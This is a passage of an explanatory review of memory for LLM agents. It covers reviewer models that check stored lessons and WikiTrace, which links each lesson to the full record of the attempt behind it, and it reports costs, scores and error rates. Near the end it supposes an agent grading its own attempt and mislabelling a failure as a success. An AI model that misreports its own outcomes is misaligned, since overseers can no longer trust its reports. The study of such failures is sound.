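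Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens as simple self-reflection, compared with 1.63 times for ReasoningBank with four attempts. The review stage added little, since the ratio was 1.75 without it. These ratios are surprisingly low for methods that make four attempts at each task instead of one, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why.

### Why review worked here when pooled judges failed

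The two reviewers' errors were almost independent. The first passed 40% of the wrong lessons and the second passed 32%. Both passed the same wrong lesson 12% of the time, close to the 12.8% (0.40 × 0.32) expected if their errors were independent. If the first reviewer had also passed every wrong lesson that the second passed, the figure would have been 32%.

This result is encouraging but rests on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong. If those counts are right, both reviewers passed only 3 of the wrong lessons.

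The kind of evidence available to the models probably explains much of the difference. The GPT judges had to decide from memory whether an obscure fact was right. The reviewers could read the company's rules, the tools' responses and four attempts at the task, so two models with similar knowledge could still notice different problems. A tool response such as a rejected payment is also more like the error from a crashed query than an opinion.

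The reviewers also had an easier starting point, since 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. If they had reviewed Haiku's 144 supposedly correct answers with the same error rates, they would have kept about 12 of the 15 correct ones and 15 of the 129 wrong ones, so more than half of the resulting memory would still be false.

Using different models helped only slightly. The full process scored 88.6% on the retail tasks with mixed models and 86.6% to 87.1% with a single model in every role. Adding a similar two-model review to ReasoningBank raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for these comparisons, so any of the differences could be due to chance.

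The reviewers can still all make the same mistake, especially since they also made the attempts under review. Their prompt puts earlier lessons in the same field as the company's rules, so a false lesson that passes review once could look like company policy in later reviews.

### Letting the agent check where a lesson came from

A system can also wait to check a lesson until an agent is about to use it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the attempt behind it. WikiTrace keeps its lessons permanently, unlike the design described earlier, which deletes its guidance after each task. The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task and is instructed to open the linked files when an action fails or when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a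 failed attempt.

In the household simulation, another memory system stored a false lesson that a task to look at an object under a lamp is complete once the object lies beside the lit lamp. An agent that followed this lesson switched on a lamp next to a vase and stopped, although it still had to pick up the vase. The lesson came from an attempt in which a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several steps, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. The record of that attempt showed that the lesson was wrong, but the agent using the lesson could not see the record.

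Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, everyday apps and retail customer service. They compared it with an agent that had the same lessons but no access to the records. They also measured how often each agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory.

| Memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
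|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (when run again) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to records (WikiTrace) | 90.2 | 4.5% |

An agent without memory also fails some of these tasks on a second try, so chance accounts for part of every figure in the last column. A model that examined the failures attributed 26 to wrong or unsuitable lessons when the agent had lessons only, and 13 when it had WikiTrace. The links raised the cost per task by 17%.

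The agent opened past records in 22% of runs on easy text-based tasks and 44% on hard ones. In 43% of the runs where it opened one, it changed its plan because of the record. WikiTrace outperformed lessons alone by 10.4 points when the agent opened a record after a problem and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

Reading the records explains only part of the benefit. WikiTrace also did better in runs where the agent never opened a record, and the agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs. The instruction to question lessons may by itself have made the agent more selective.

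WikiTrace received the true outcome of every past attempt, so the experiment tested whether agents can catch false lessons, not false success labels. If an agent judged its own attempt and mislabelled a failure as a success, the system would write a summary explaining why the attempt had worked. An agent that opened the record might notice a fabrication, but probably not an honest misreading. It would also have less reason to open it, because the instruction to check lessons from failed attempts would not apply.
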